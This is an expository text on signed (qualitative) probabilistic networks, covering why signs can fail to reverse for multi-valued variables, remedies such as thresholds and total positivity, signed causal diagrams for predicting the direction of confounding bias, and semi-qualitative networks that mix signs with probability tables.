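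Liu and Wellman proved that the general problem is hard even when all the probabilities are available. Suppose we want the probability of a variable Y in a large numerical network. We add two true-or-false variables, D and T, with arrows from D and Y to T. T is certain if D is true and Y is false, has probability k if D is false and Y is true, and is impossible otherwise. The probability of T is then 1 − P(y) if D is true and k × P(y) if D is false, so D makes T more likely exactly when P(y) is below 1/(1 + k).

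We can narrow down P(y) if it is above one half by finding the sign of D's influence for different values of k, and a similar construction works below one half. A fast method for finding signs would therefore also approximate probabilities quickly. Approximating them is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case probably doesn't exist. In this construction, the direction of D's influence on T depends on Y, so even finding a situational sign from a full set of probabilities is hard in the worst case. Bolt and colleagues avoid this calculation by asking an expert.

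That proof concerns networks with exact probabilities. In *Complexity Results for Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2006), Johan Kwisthout and Gerard Tel studied networks in which each arrow has only a range of possible strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that inference in these networks is NP-hard, even if the ends of the ranges are restricted to multiples of one quarter. Ordinary signs correspond to much coarser ranges, such as 0 to 1 for a plus, and the basic algorithm is fast for those. Kwisthout and Tel left open where between these two cases the problem becomes hard, so their proof does not settle whether a fast algorithm exists for networks with only strong and weak influences.

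## Variables with more than two values

In networks whose variables have more than two values, the published algorithms can return a plus or minus that is false. A question mark, though a weak answer, is never false. The errors arise when reasoning from effect to cause. Reversing an influence between two true-or-false variables preserves its sign, but Carter showed in 2022 that this is not true of all variables, although most researchers had assumed it was for three decades.

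### A plus that does not reverse

Carter's counterexample uses the same three-valued variables, X and Y, that illustrated stochastic dominance earlier. Their joint probabilities are:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| **X = 2** | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| **X = 3** | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| **Total** | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 1.000 |

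X positively influences Y, because every threshold probability for Y rises with X. To reason in the other direction, we divide each column by its total:

| | X at least 2 | X equal to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Y = 1** | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| **Y = 2** | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| **Y = 3** | 0.73 | 0.36 |

When Y rises from 2 to 3, the probability that X is at least 2 falls from 0.83 to 0.73, so Y does not positively influence X.

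The fall occurs because X = 1 produces Y = 2 with probability only 0.154 but Y = 3 with probability 0.231, which makes Y = 2 stronger evidence against X = 1 than Y = 3 is. Dominance allows this because it compares the chances of reaching each threshold, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of the exact value observed.

### The misread theorem

The mistake goes back to a theorem that the economist Paul Milgrom published in 1981. It concerns the monotone likelihood ratio, a property that X and Y have if

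P(x | y) / P(x | y′) ≥ P(x′ | y) / P(x′ | y′)

whenever x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′. In words, raising Y multiplies the probability of a high X by at least as large a factor as the probability of a low X. The theorem is that X and Y have this property if and only if X positively influences Y for every prior distribution of Y.

A network has only one prior distribution of Y, and whether an influence is positive may depend on that prior. In Carter's example, suppose a different prior rules out Y = 1 and keeps the other two values in their original proportions. The influence is then no longer positive, because the probability that Y is 3 is 0.075/0.125 = 0.60 if X is 1, 0.40 if X is 2 and 0.50 if X is 3.

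Wellman stated the theorem correctly in his thesis, including the words about any prior. But his proof that reversal preserves signs wrongly assumes that every arrow with a plus has a monotone likelihood ratio. Since that property is symmetric, the reversed arrow seemed to get a plus too. Carter reports that Druzdzel and Henrion used the same false equivalence in 1993 to prove that influences are symmetric. Parsons listed symmetry as a theorem in 1995, and it became standard in the field.

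The misreading does no harm with two values, as a proof in Renooij's 1996 thesis makes clear. For true-or-false variables, both positive influence and the monotone likelihood ratio reduce to

P(a, b) × P(not-a, not-b) ≥ P(a, not-b) × P(not-a, b).

Changing the prior of B multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number, so a plus sign that holds for one prior holds for every prior.

Counterexamples had long been in print. Carter points to several in the statistician Erich Lehmann's 1966 article "Some Concepts of Dependence", which *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* lists in its references. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives two more, although its introduction credits Wellman with showing that reversal preserves monotonicity.

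### The temperature probe

Druzdzel and Henrion illustrated their algorithm with part of a network for a space shuttle's engine. A high temperature near two tanks raises the reading of a temperature probe and heats the oxidizer tank. Both kinds of heat make a leak from that tank more likely, and a leak lowers the reading of a pressure probe. Given a high reading on the temperature probe, the algorithm returns a plus for the temperature near the tanks, for the oxidizer's temperature and for a leak. It returns a minus for the pressure reading, and a zero for a faulty valve, which is unrelated to the temperature.

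Carter describes probabilities that fit the signs on the arrows but not these conclusions. The temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The probe normally shows the exact temperature, but occasionally it has a fault and shows a random value between 5 and 10. A higher temperature never makes a high reading less likely, so the plus on the arrow from temperature to probe is correct.

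A reading of 4.9 must be genuine, because a faulty probe never shows less than 5. A reading of 6 could come from a faulty probe, and then the temperature could be anything. If the probe is faulty 2 percent of the time, the probability that the temperature is at least 4 is 1 after a reading of 4.9, but 0.984 after a reading of 6.

The false plus affects every sign that depends on it. Suppose a leak occurs exactly when the temperature near the tanks reaches 4. Then the higher reading makes a leak slightly less likely. If the probability of a leak instead rises in proportion to the temperature, the higher reading makes a leak more likely, because the expected temperature rises from 4.9 to about 5.96. The signs on the arrows are compatible with both cases, so the leak should have a question mark. Carter replaces all the algorithm's pluses and minuses with question marks and keeps only the zero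 for the valve, because it depends on the graph alone.

With these numbers the error is less than two percentage points, and a technician could reasonably ignore it. In Carter's table the drop is ten points. A program that works only with signs can't distinguish a small violation from a large one.

### Reasoning from cause to effect

Prediction requires no reversal, and the sign rules for it hold for any number of values. Suppose A affects C only through B, which has the values b₁ < b₂ < … < bₙ. Choose a threshold c₀ for C and write g(b) for P(C ≥ c₀ | b). The probability that C reaches the threshold is g(b₁) if B has its lowest value, and it changes by g(bₖ) − g(bₖ₋₁) with each further step that B takes. Averaging over B therefore gives

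P(C ≥ c₀ | a) = g(b₁) + Σ [g(bₖ) − g(bₖ₋₁)] × P(B ≥ bₖ | a),

where k runs from 2 to n. Subtracting the same expression for a lower value a′ leaves

P(C ≥ c₀ | a) − P(C ≥ c₀ | a′) = Σ [g(bₖ) − g(bₖ₋₁)] × [P(B ≥ bₖ | a) − P(B ≥ bₖ | a′)].

In every term, the first bracket has the sign of the arrow from B to C, and the second has the sign of the arrow from A to B. Each term, and therefore the sum, has the product of these two signs. This is true for every threshold c₀, as dominance requires. If B has two values, the sum has a single term and becomes the chain rule for true-or-false variables.

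For example, suppose an alarm is added to Carter's table and sounds with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when Y is 1, 2 or 3. The probability that it sounds is 0.1 + 0.2 × P(Y ≥ 2 | x) + 0.5 × P(Y = 3 | x), which is 0.29, 0.35 or 0.43 when X is 1, 2 or 3.

VanderWeele and Robins prove that if every path that follows the arrows from A to Y is positive, raising A never lowers the chance that Y reaches any given threshold. The result requires that any common causes of A and Y are known or otherwise blocked, but variables between A and Y may share unobserved causes.

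A decision usually meets this requirement because nothing else in the model influences it. The conclusion that digitalis slows the heart therefore still holds, even though heart rate has many values. The error matters least in planning, where most questions are about the consequences of an action.

### Reasoning from effect to cause

Diagnosis can fail, and so can reasoning from one effect of a common cause to another, because it begins with a diagnostic step. VanderWeele and Robins illustrate this with a cause C that is true with probability 0.5. It influences a three-valued variable A and a true-or-false variable Y. Half of the time A is 0, whether or not C is true. Otherwise A is 1 if C is false and 2 if C is true. Y is true exactly when C is. (Their version also has an arrow from A to Y, but it makes no difference in any case that can occur.)

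Both arrows from C have a plus, so multiplying the signs gives the prediction that a higher A makes Y more likely. But the probability of Y is 0.5 if A is 0, zero if A is 1, and 1 if A is 2. A could be a detector that shows 0 when it is switched off. A reading of 0 is then no evidence about C, but the higher reading of 1 proves that C is false.

The cause has only two values in this example, but only the number of values of the observed variable matters. If the observed variable Z is true-or-false, the forward rule ensures that P(z | x) rises with the value x of any cause X that has only positive paths to Z. By Bayes' rule, learning that Z is true multiplies the probability of each x by P(z | x) / P(z). This factor is larger for higher values of X, so the distribution of X moves upwards, and forward steps can then carry the change to X's other effects. VanderWeele and Robins prove a more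 general result about the expected value of the unobserved variable. Their result allows several common causes, as long as each affects both variables in the same direction.

### Which algorithms are affected

To Carter's knowledge, every current inference algorithm either reverses arrows or passes signs against them. Wellman's method of removing variables goes wrong when a question requires a reversal. Druzdzel and Henrion's algorithm goes wrong when it passes a sign from child to parent. So do its two main successors, the 2002 method for several observations (Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons) and the 2009 revision (van Kouwen, Renooij and Schot). The error can also affect context-specific signs and semi-qualitative networks, which combine signs with numerical probabilities.

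The scheme Henrion and Druzdzel proposed in 1990 is unaffected because they limited it to binary variables. Renooij and van der Gaag stated the same limit in a 1998 paper on decision-making. Carter could not tell whether some later extensions, including those for non-monotonic influences and kappa strengths, were meant only for binary variables. The conclusions about Harry's sneezing are also unaffected, since all seven variables involved are true-or-false.

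### Cutting variables at a threshold

Carter's first remedy is to make every variable binary by choosing a threshold, so that the shuttle's probe would indicate only whether the temperature is above a critical level. He points out that message-passing algorithms already classify an observation as high or low before they start.

This works well in the shuttle example. The probability that the temperature is at least 4 is 0.98 if a technician knows only that the reading is at least 5, and 0.20 if the technician knows only that the reading is below 5. The plus is correct for this comparison, although it was false for the one between readings of 6 and 4.9.

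But cutting a variable in the middle of a chain can break the independence that the graph represents, as merging values did in the haemophilia example. Suppose X and Y in the chain from X to Y to the alarm are both cut so that 2 and 3 count as high. When Y is high, the alarm sounds with probability 0.60 if X is low and 0.52 if X is high, because a low X makes Y = 3 more likely than Y = 2. The binary network therefore needs an extra arrow from X to the alarm, with a minus sign. Since the path through Y still has a plus, the overall influence of X on the alarm becomes a question mark, whereas the original chain correctly gave a plus.

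The results of VanderWeele and Robins suggest a less drastic change. The builder can keep the existing variables and give the observed one a true-or-false child, such as "the reading is at least 5", where the user enters the observation. This preserves the original independences and gives the correct sign for a single observation. However, the answer applies to someone who has learned only that the reading is high. If the user has seen the exact reading, the program does not use that additional evidence.

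### Settling for association

One can also keep the algorithms and draw weaker conclusions from them. Variables are associated if every two non-decreasing functions of them have non-negative covariance. Carter notes that a positive influence of X on Y makes the two variables associated, and association is symmetric.

Association supports comparisons between groups of values. For any two thresholds it implies that

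P(X ≥ x₀ | Y ≥ y₀) ≥ P(X ≥ x₀).

If y₀ is the highest value of Y, this means that observing Y = y₀ can't lower the probability that X reaches any given threshold. Similarly, observing the lowest value can't raise it. In Carter's table, the probability that X is at least 2 is 0.675 before observing Y, 0.73 after observing Y = 3 and 0.53 after observing Y = 1. For a value in the middle, association doesn't determine whether the probability rises or falls. In this table, observing Y = 2 raises it more than observing Y = 3 does.

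Wellman's argument against quadrant dependence also applies to association. A technician has to act on a particular reading, and association doesn't determine whether a reading of 6 should cause more concern about a leak than a reading of 4.9. Association is enough to show whether hot tanks and high readings tend to go together, but the algorithms appear to offer much more than that.

### Requiring the monotone likelihood ratio

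Builders could also reserve the plus for pairs of variables with a monotone likelihood ratio. Statisticians call the equivalent condition on joint probabilities total positivity of order 2. It requires that

p(x, y′) × p(x′, y) ≤ p(x, y) × p(x′, y′)

for all x < x′ and y < y′. Swapping X and Y leaves the inequality unchanged, so the sign is the same in both directions. The property also carries over along chains, by a standard identity for determinants.

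If no probability is zero, it is enough to check the two-by-two blocks formed by neighbouring rows and columns. A three-by-three table has four of these blocks, and Carter's table passes the test in three. It fails in the block with X = 1 and 2 and Y = 2 and 3, where 0.075 × 0.150 = 0.01125 is larger than 0.050 × 0.100 = 0.005.

Carter objects that the condition is very strong and that many relationships people would ordinarily call positive do not satisfy it. Examples include the shuttle's probe and any instrument whose faults tend to produce high readings. Experts would also find the condition harder to judge, because they would have to compare ratios of probabilities for exact values. If they kept giving signs in the everyday sense, the program would draw false conclusions.

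Another problem arises when an effect has a second, unobserved cause. Suppose a patient has a mild injury with probability 0.5 and, independently, a severe one with probability 0.5. The patient reports a pain score of 1 with neither injury, 2 with only the mild one, and 3 with the severe one, with or without the mild one. Each arrow has a monotone likelihood ratio, whatever the value of the other cause. Yet the probability of a mild injury is 1 given a score of 2 and only 0.5 given a score of 3, so a program that passed the plus from the score to the mild injury would still be wrong.

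To avoid this, the builder would have to check the ratio after averaging over all the unobserved parents. This check requires numerical probabilities, as does the repaired definition of product synergy.

Carter also mentions a weaker definition, under which a plus means that X positively influences Y and Y positively influences X. This too is symmetric, but whether Y positively influences X depends on how common each value of X is. A sign that was correct in one hospital could be wrong in another with different patients, so signs would lose much of their robustness. The pain score meets this definition for each value of the other cause, so it is a counterexample here too.

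### Total positivity and convergent arrows

The strictest version applies total positivity to all the variables at once. Any two complete states can be combined into two new ones, the first taking the higher value of each variable and the second taking the lower. The condition requires that the product of the original states' probabilities be no greater than the product of the new states' probabilities. Harry's network violates this condition. He can sneeze with only a cold or with only an allergy, so the product for those two states is positive. The state formed from their lower values has him sneezing with neither, which never happens in this model, so the product for the new states is zero.

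Lodhia, Hütter and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity in Linear Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, show that the same conflict arises for normally distributed variables. For these, total positivity means that no two variables have a negative correlation when all the others are held fixed. If an effect has two independent causes, the correlation between the causes with the effect held fixed has the sign of

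0 − (correlation of the first cause with the effect) × (correlation of the second cause with the effect).

The dependence between two causes given their common effect is negative if both causes have a positive influence on it, so total positivity rules out explaining away and therefore most networks with convergent arrows.

Their alternative is a model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise, and no weight is negative. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring each variable to rise, in the sense of dominance, with all those before it when parents are listed before children. This condition can fail in other orders. For normal distributions, it holds in every order only if the distribution is totally positive. A definition that allowed builders to reverse arrows freely would therefore exclude most convergent arrows, at least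 in these models.

In these models, passing a sign from an effect to a cause works, and it is a more modest operation than redrawing the graph. Lodhia and colleagues note that all such distributions are positively associated, so no pair of variables has a negative correlation. When two variables are jointly normal, a change in one moves the distribution of the other up or down without altering its shape, so a correlation of at least zero is enough for dominance in both directions. A single observation gives the right sign throughout the network, even though the variables have infinitely many values.

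One of their examples is an invented crop network in which a plant's genetic potential and environment both promote growth, and growth increases seed weight. With the probabilities given, each extra unit of seed weight raises the expected genetic potential by about 0.33 units. If a grower has measured the plant's growth, genes and environment explain each other away, and each extra unit of environmental potential lowers the expected genetic potential by 0.77 units.

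## Signed arrows in causal diagrams

Epidemiologists put signs on arrows to answer questions about interventions. They may want to know whether a drug would prevent deaths, using only the records of patients whose doctors chose whether to prescribe it, and whether something missing from those records makes the drug look better or worse than it is. Their diagrams have the same form as belief networks, but every arrow runs from cause to effect, so an arrow from paw marks to cat would be a mistake. *Causal Diagrams* (2020) points out that researchers can sometimes work out the direction of a bias from a diagram with signs, but not from one without them.

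### Two definitions of a signed arrow

In a causal diagram, a person's outcome Y is a function of its parents and a random term, which covers everything else that affects Y for that person. If we fix the random term and every parent except A, the function gives the outcome the person would have under each value of A, including values that never occurred.

VanderWeele and Robins say that A has a positive monotonic effect on Y if raising A never lowers any individual's Y, whatever the values of Y's other parents and the random term. A weak positive monotonic effect concerns only the distribution of Y, and is the same condition as Wellman's positive influence.

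Every monotonic effect is also a weak one, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a drug has these effects in two populations:

| | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Recover either way | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First population** | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| **Second population** | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

In both populations, 70 percent of patients recover with the drug and 50 percent without it, so the weak effect is positive. But in the second population, the drug prevents one patient in ten from recovering, so it has no monotonic effect. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the two populations, because it shows each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, never both. Most of VanderWeele and Robins's rules require only the weak version.

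An arrow gets a plus if the effect is monotonically increasing and a minus if it is monotonically decreasing. Otherwise it has no sign, which is equivalent to a question mark in a qualitative probabilistic network. Signs multiply along a path, as they do in those networks.

### The sign of an intervention

A back-door path from A to Y starts with an arrow into A, as in drug ← severity → death, and creates an association that isn't due to A's effect on Y. Researchers can remove this association by comparing people with the same values of a set of variables that blocks every back-door path, provided A affects none of those variables. The earlier rule then applies, so if every directed path from A to Y is positive, raising A can't lower Y's chance of exceeding any threshold.

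VanderWeele and Robins prove that if all directed paths from A to Y have the same sign, A cannot have opposite average effects on Y in groups defined by a variable that A does not affect. For example, if a drug helped men and harmed women on average, the paths from drug to outcome could not all have the same definite sign.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference* warns that A can cause B on average, and B can cause C on average, without A causing C on average. For example, suppose a leaflet persuades every younger patient, but no older ones, to take a drug. The drug lowers the chance of recovery by 0.10 in younger patients and raises it by 0.30 in older ones. If half the patients are young, the leaflet increases use of the drug and the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 on average, but the leaflet lowers it by 0.05. In a signed diagram, the arrow from drug to recovery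 would have no sign because the direction of the effect depends on age, so nobody could wrongly conclude from the signs that the leaflet improves recovery. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014) raise a related problem for meta-analysis, where researchers may have published associations between pairs of variables but not the original data.

### The direction of confounding

Signs can also predict the direction of an association that arises from both causal effects and common causes. If all directed paths between two variables are positive and each common cause changes both variables in the same direction, their covariance can't be negative. If all these paths are negative and each common cause changes the variables in opposite directions, it can't be positive.

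In the earlier example of a drug that doctors give mainly to severe cases, the directed path from treatment to death is negative, but severity makes both treatment and death more likely, so the rule makes no prediction. The risk of death was 0.40 with the drug and 0.60 without it in severe cases, and 0.05 with it and 0.10 without it in mild cases. Severe cases made up 80 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated ones. Suppose they also make up half of all patients.

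If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5 percent would die. If nobody did, 35 percent would die, so the true effect is −0.125. But the crude difference between treated and untreated patients was 0.33 − 0.20 = +0.13. The bias is the crude difference minus the true effect, or 0.255.

To find the sign of the bias without these numbers, let A be treatment, Y death and C severity. The bias equals

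[P(c | a) − P(c)] × [P(y | a, c) − P(y | a, not-c)] + [P(c) − P(c | not-a)] × [P(y | not-a, c) − P(y | not-a, not-c)].

In the example this is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.255. If severe cases are more likely to receive the drug, and severity raises the risk of death both with and without it, every bracket is positive, so the bias is too. If severity made treatment less likely, the bias would be negative. VanderWeele, Miguel Hernán and Robins published this rule in 2008.

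The formula doesn't depend on the sign of the drug's effect, so researchers can use it to find that sign. Suppose a better drug lowers the risk of death from 0.60 to 0.20 in severe cases and from 0.10 to 0.02 in mild ones, and its true overall effect is −0.24. With the same pattern of treatment, 16.4 percent of treated patients die, compared with 20 percent of untreated patients. A researcher with no data on severity sees only the difference of −0.036. But severity can only have pushed this difference upwards, so the drug must lower the risk of death by at least 0.036.

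The crude difference for the first drug supports no such conclusion, because the bias alone would produce a positive association. The argument also fails if another unmeasured common cause works in the opposite direction. For instance, wealthier patients might be more likely to get the drug and less likely to die. The total bias could then be positive or negative, just as conflicting paths give a question mark.

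A similar argument applies to measurement errors. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (2024) describes a result by VanderWeele and Hernán for a two-valued cause and effect. If the errors in measuring them are positively correlated, a negative association is stronger evidence of a negative effect than if the errors were independent.

### An imperfect measure of the confounder

Sometimes researchers have a rough measure of the missing variable. Suppose a nurse rates each patient as severe or mild and is right 80 percent of the time, regardless of treatment and outcome. Comparing patients with the same rating, then averaging over the two ratings, gives a difference of +0.0625 for the first drug. This is between the crude difference of +0.13 and the true effect of −0.125, but it still has the wrong sign.

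Ogburn and VanderWeele had proved in 2012 that the partly adjusted estimate lies between the other two if the confounder affects the average outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people. Nobody can check this condition directly when the confounder is unobserved. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, showed that it is enough to check it for the measured proxy. With D for the proxy, the chain rule gives, among treated people,

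P(y | a, d) − P(y | a, not-d) = [P(y | a, c) − P(y | a, not-c)] × [P(c | a, d) − P(c | a, not-d)].

The same equation holds for untreated people. The last bracket has the same sign in both groups because the rating is equally reliable in both. So the proxy's association with the outcome has the same direction in both groups only if the confounder's effect does.

In the example, patients rated "severe" died more often than the others, both with treatment (0.38 against 0.23) and without it (0.35 against 0.13), so the condition holds. Adjustment lowered the estimate from 0.13 to 0.0625, and the true effect must lie further in the same direction, so it is at most 0.0625 and may be below zero.

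Peña also generated 10,000 sets of probabilities at random. The condition held in 4,891 of them, and in all of these the partly adjusted estimate lay between the crude estimate and the true effect, as the theorem implies. It also did so in 4,460 of the remaining 5,109, for a total of 94 percent. But it was typically closer to the crude estimate, especially when the proxy was poor. Peña warns that probabilities drawn at random may not resemble those in real epidemiology.

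The results also hold if D is a cause of the confounder, such as socio-economic status when health is the confounder. Peña uses this case to predict the bias in an unstudied population. Suppose the outcome depends on treatment and health in the new population as it does in a first studied population, doctors assign treatment as they do in a second, and status affects health in the same way in all three. If higher status goes with higher values of the outcome among both treated and untreated people in the first population, and with more treatment in the second, then an estimate adjusted for status in the new population can't be below the true effect. Researchers can then decide whether such an estimate would answer their question before paying to collect the data.

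### A positive covariance that misleads

As with Carter's table, a positive covariance doesn't mean that each higher value of one variable makes high values of the other more likely. Another counterexample by VanderWeele and Robins shows this even when every arrow has a plus in the strong, individual sense. We can illustrate it with an imaginary town where half the men work in a mine. A third of the men would smoke in any job, a third would never smoke, and a third smoke only if they work in the mine. Men who don't work in the mine have no lung damage. Miners have moderate damage if they don't smoke and severe damage if they do.

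Mining never makes a man less likely to smoke, and neither mining nor smoking ever reduces lung damage, so all three arrows are positive. For 60 men, the numbers are:

| Lung damage | Men | Smokers | Proportion who smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The covariance between smoking and damage is positive, as the rule predicts. Yet a man with moderate damage is less likely to smoke than a man with none, because moderate damage occurs only in miners who don't smoke. Recording only whether a man has any damage solves the problem, as a threshold did for the shuttle's probe. Two-thirds of the men with damage smoke, compared with one-third of those without.

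### Testing for a hidden common cause

Smoking can cause cardiovascular disease by promoting blood clots. VanderWeele and Robins consider how to measure this effect separately from any effect through high cholesterol (hypercholesterolaemia), which narrows the arteries. A natural method is to compare smokers and non-smokers with the same cholesterol status and level of stress, a measured common cause. But this can give a wrong estimate if an unmeasured variable, such as an inherited condition, affects both cholesterol and cardiovascular disease.

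The difficulty is a form of explaining away. If smoking and the inherited condition both raise cholesterol, then among people with high cholesterol, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to have the condition. These non-smokers may therefore have more heart disease, even though smoking is harmful.

This suggests a test for hidden common causes. If the arrow from smoking to heart disease is positive and there is no hidden common cause, smokers should have at least as high a rate of heart disease as non-smokers at every combination of cholesterol and stress. (The paper prints this inequality reversed, but a positive effect requires the direction given here.) Suppose that, among highly stressed people with high cholesterol, 12 of 200 smokers and 30 of 200 non-smokers have heart disease. The rate for smokers minus the rate for non-smokers is −0.09, with a standard error of about 0.03, so chance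 is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who is sure of the rest of the diagram can conclude that a hidden common cause exists.

The opposite result would establish little, since a hidden cause may be too weak to reverse the difference. A researcher who checks many groups must also allow for occasional negative results by chance. VanderWeele and Robins derive the test but don't apply it to data.

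### Comparing people who share an effect

In the cholesterol example, holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes. Earlier, the sign of such an association came from product synergy, an inequality between products of probabilities. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, instead derive the sign from knowledge of mechanisms. They consider an effect with two causes, neither of which ever prevents it. Each occurrence of the effect then happens in at least one of four ways: without either cause, through the first alone, through the second alone, or through a mechanism that needs both. Each way may also require background conditions that the diagram leaves out.

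Knowing that one of these ways always works, or never does, can settle the sign. For causes that are independent to begin with, the covariance has these signs:

| What the researcher knows | Effect present | Effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| The effect never occurs without at least one of the causes | − | − if the background conditions for each cause acting alone are independent |
| One particular cause is always enough by itself | − | 0 |
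| One particular cause works only together with the other | + | − |
| No mechanism needs both causes | − | 0 if the background conditions are all independent |

As before, a plus or minus allows for zero. A biologist may find these questions easier than judging a product of probabilities, but answering them requires knowledge of the subject. The signs on the two arrows don't determine the answers, as VanderWeele and Robins (2007) also explain in *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning*.

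The 2009 paper applies the last row to a simplified version of a psychiatric study by Hudson and colleagues. They recruited 300 pairs of obese siblings to find out whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating share a familial cause. Among people with manic-depressive disorder, those who also binged were more likely to have a sibling with manic-depressive disorder.

If there were no shared familial cause, a person's manic-depressive disorder could come from genes that a sibling may share, or from the person's own environment, which might also cause binge eating. Binge eating would then be evidence for the environmental cause, so the genetic cause would be less likely, and so would the disorder in the sibling. The association between the person's binge eating and the sibling's disorder should therefore be negative or zero, but Hudson and colleagues found a positive one, with a confidence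 interval that excluded zero. VanderWeele and Robins conclude that a shared familial cause exists, though it could be genetic or environmental.

This conclusion holds only if no mechanism for manic-depressive disorder requires both the genes and the environmental exposure. If some cases require both, the two causes might reinforce each other, and the positive association would no longer rule anything out. The diagram also omits obesity, although the study included only obese people and binge eating can cause obesity.

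### Where the stronger definition matters

Some questions require the stronger assumption that a cause affects no one in the opposite direction. CausalAI, a research group, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how a job-training programme affects promotion among people who would take part only if invited. Suppose a random invitation raises participation from 10 to 50 percent and promotion from 20 to 26 percent, and affects promotion only through participation. If the invitation discourages no one from taking part, the additional 40 percent who take part account for the whole increase in promotions. The programme therefore raises their chance of promotion by 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15.

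Suppose that 50 percent of people take part only if invited and 10 percent only if not invited. Participation still rises from 10 to 50 percent, so the weak effect is positive. If the programme raises the chance of promotion by 0.10 in the first group and lowers it by 0.10 in the second, the invitation raises the overall chance of promotion by 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, as before. The same calculation, 0.06 / 0.40, gives an effect of 0.15, which is wrong for both groups.

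In 1994, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist used the assumption that an invitation never discourages anyone from taking part. *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* extends the approach to causal diagrams in which researchers make such assumptions about particular arrows, and studies which questions about individual outcomes they can then answer from data.

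## Using signs to build, check and learn numerical networks

A builder who wants a full numerical network can still begin with signs. Renooij and van der Gaag recommend asking experts for a sign on each arrow as soon as the graph is ready, then passing signs through the network to see whether the resulting answers make sense. The experts then supply the probability tables a few at a time, and the builder tests the network again after each batch. This can reveal a missing or misplaced arrow before the experts have filled in every table.

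### How signs limit a probability table

Each sign also limits the numbers that experts can later give. A small network from Feelders and van der Gaag, in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, shows how. In it, a brain tumour and a raised level of calcium in the blood can each cause a coma, and both arrows to coma carry a plus. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a coma at 0.80 with both conditions and 0.05 with neither. The signs then restrict the other two entries:

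| | Raised calcium | Normal calcium |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumour** | 0.80 | from 0.05 to 0.80 |
| **No tumour** | from 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the expert later gives 0.90 for a tumour alone, the builder knows that at least one of the numbers or signs is wrong.

Signs can also help a builder choose a formula for a whole table. Noisy-OR combines causes by the logical rule "or". With three causes there are 256 such rules, but builders rarely use any except "or" and "and" because they often can't tell how the others will behave. Van Gerven and colleagues work out which influences and synergies a rule implies, so a builder can start from the signs an expert expects and look for a rule that produces them.

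### Networks with both signs and numbers

A half-finished network has tables for some variables and only signs for others. Renooij and van der Gaag call such a network semi-qualitative and reason with it by turning both signs and tables into ranges. A plus means the parent changes the probability of the child by between 0 and 1, a minus by between −1 and 0, and a question mark by between −1 and 1. A table gives a narrower range. The program multiplies ranges along a path and adds the ranges of parallel paths.

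For example, suppose the experts have supplied tables for typhoid and diarrhoea in the antibiotics network, but only a plus for the arrow from antibiotics to the change in gut bacteria. Antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid from 0.35 to 0.01.

| Path from antibiotics to diarrhoea | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Through typhoid | −0.34 × [0.79, 0.80] | −0.272 to −0.269 |
| Through bacteria | [0, 1] × [0.14, 0.15] | 0 to 0.150 |
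| Both together | sum of the two | −0.272 to −0.119 |

Whatever the missing table contains, antibiotics lower the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.119. Signs alone gave an ambiguous answer ("?"). In a larger example with 14 variables, Renooij and van der Gaag start with three ambiguous answers. After the experts fill in eight tables, one answer has a range of 0.02 to 0.32, so its sign is a plus. The other two are still ambiguous.

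The ranges have drawbacks that plain signs lack. Reversing an arrow keeps the sign but not the range, so the program has to assume the widest range with that sign until it has enough numbers to apply Bayes' rule. As with strong and weak signs, the running time can also grow exponentially unless the program limits how often a range can change.

Ranges can also be wider than necessary, because they don't record which context each difference came from. An exact method treats every missing probability as an unknown and finds the largest and smallest effects that the signs allow. In the antibiotics example, let u and v be the probabilities of a change in the bacteria without and with the drug. The effect of antibiotics on the probability of diarrhoea is

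0.1401v − 0.1435u − 0.2686,

and the plus sign requires u ≤ v. The effect is −0.129 when u = 0 and v = 1, and −0.272 when both are 1. These are the two extremes, so the drug lowers the probability by at least 0.129, slightly more than the ranges showed.

In larger networks the formula contains products of unknowns, and finding its smallest and largest values is a task for optimisation software. The software can keep the products short by introducing intermediate unknowns, much as ordinary inference removes variables one at a time. In the worst case the problem is NP^PP-complete, and so harder than inference with only signs or only numbers.

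In the name NP^PP, NP covers problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. PP includes deciding whether an event in a numerical network has a probability above one half, which is already hard. To solve an NP^PP problem, a program may have to search through a huge number of candidates, in this case ways of filling in the missing tables, and do a hard probability calculation to check each one. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder.

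### Checking a finished network

Even after every probability table has been filled in, the network as a whole may behave strangely. For instance, more severe symptoms may make a severe disease less likely, which they should not. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2012) calls a network isotone in distribution if raising the observed values never lowers the probability that the output reaches any given threshold.

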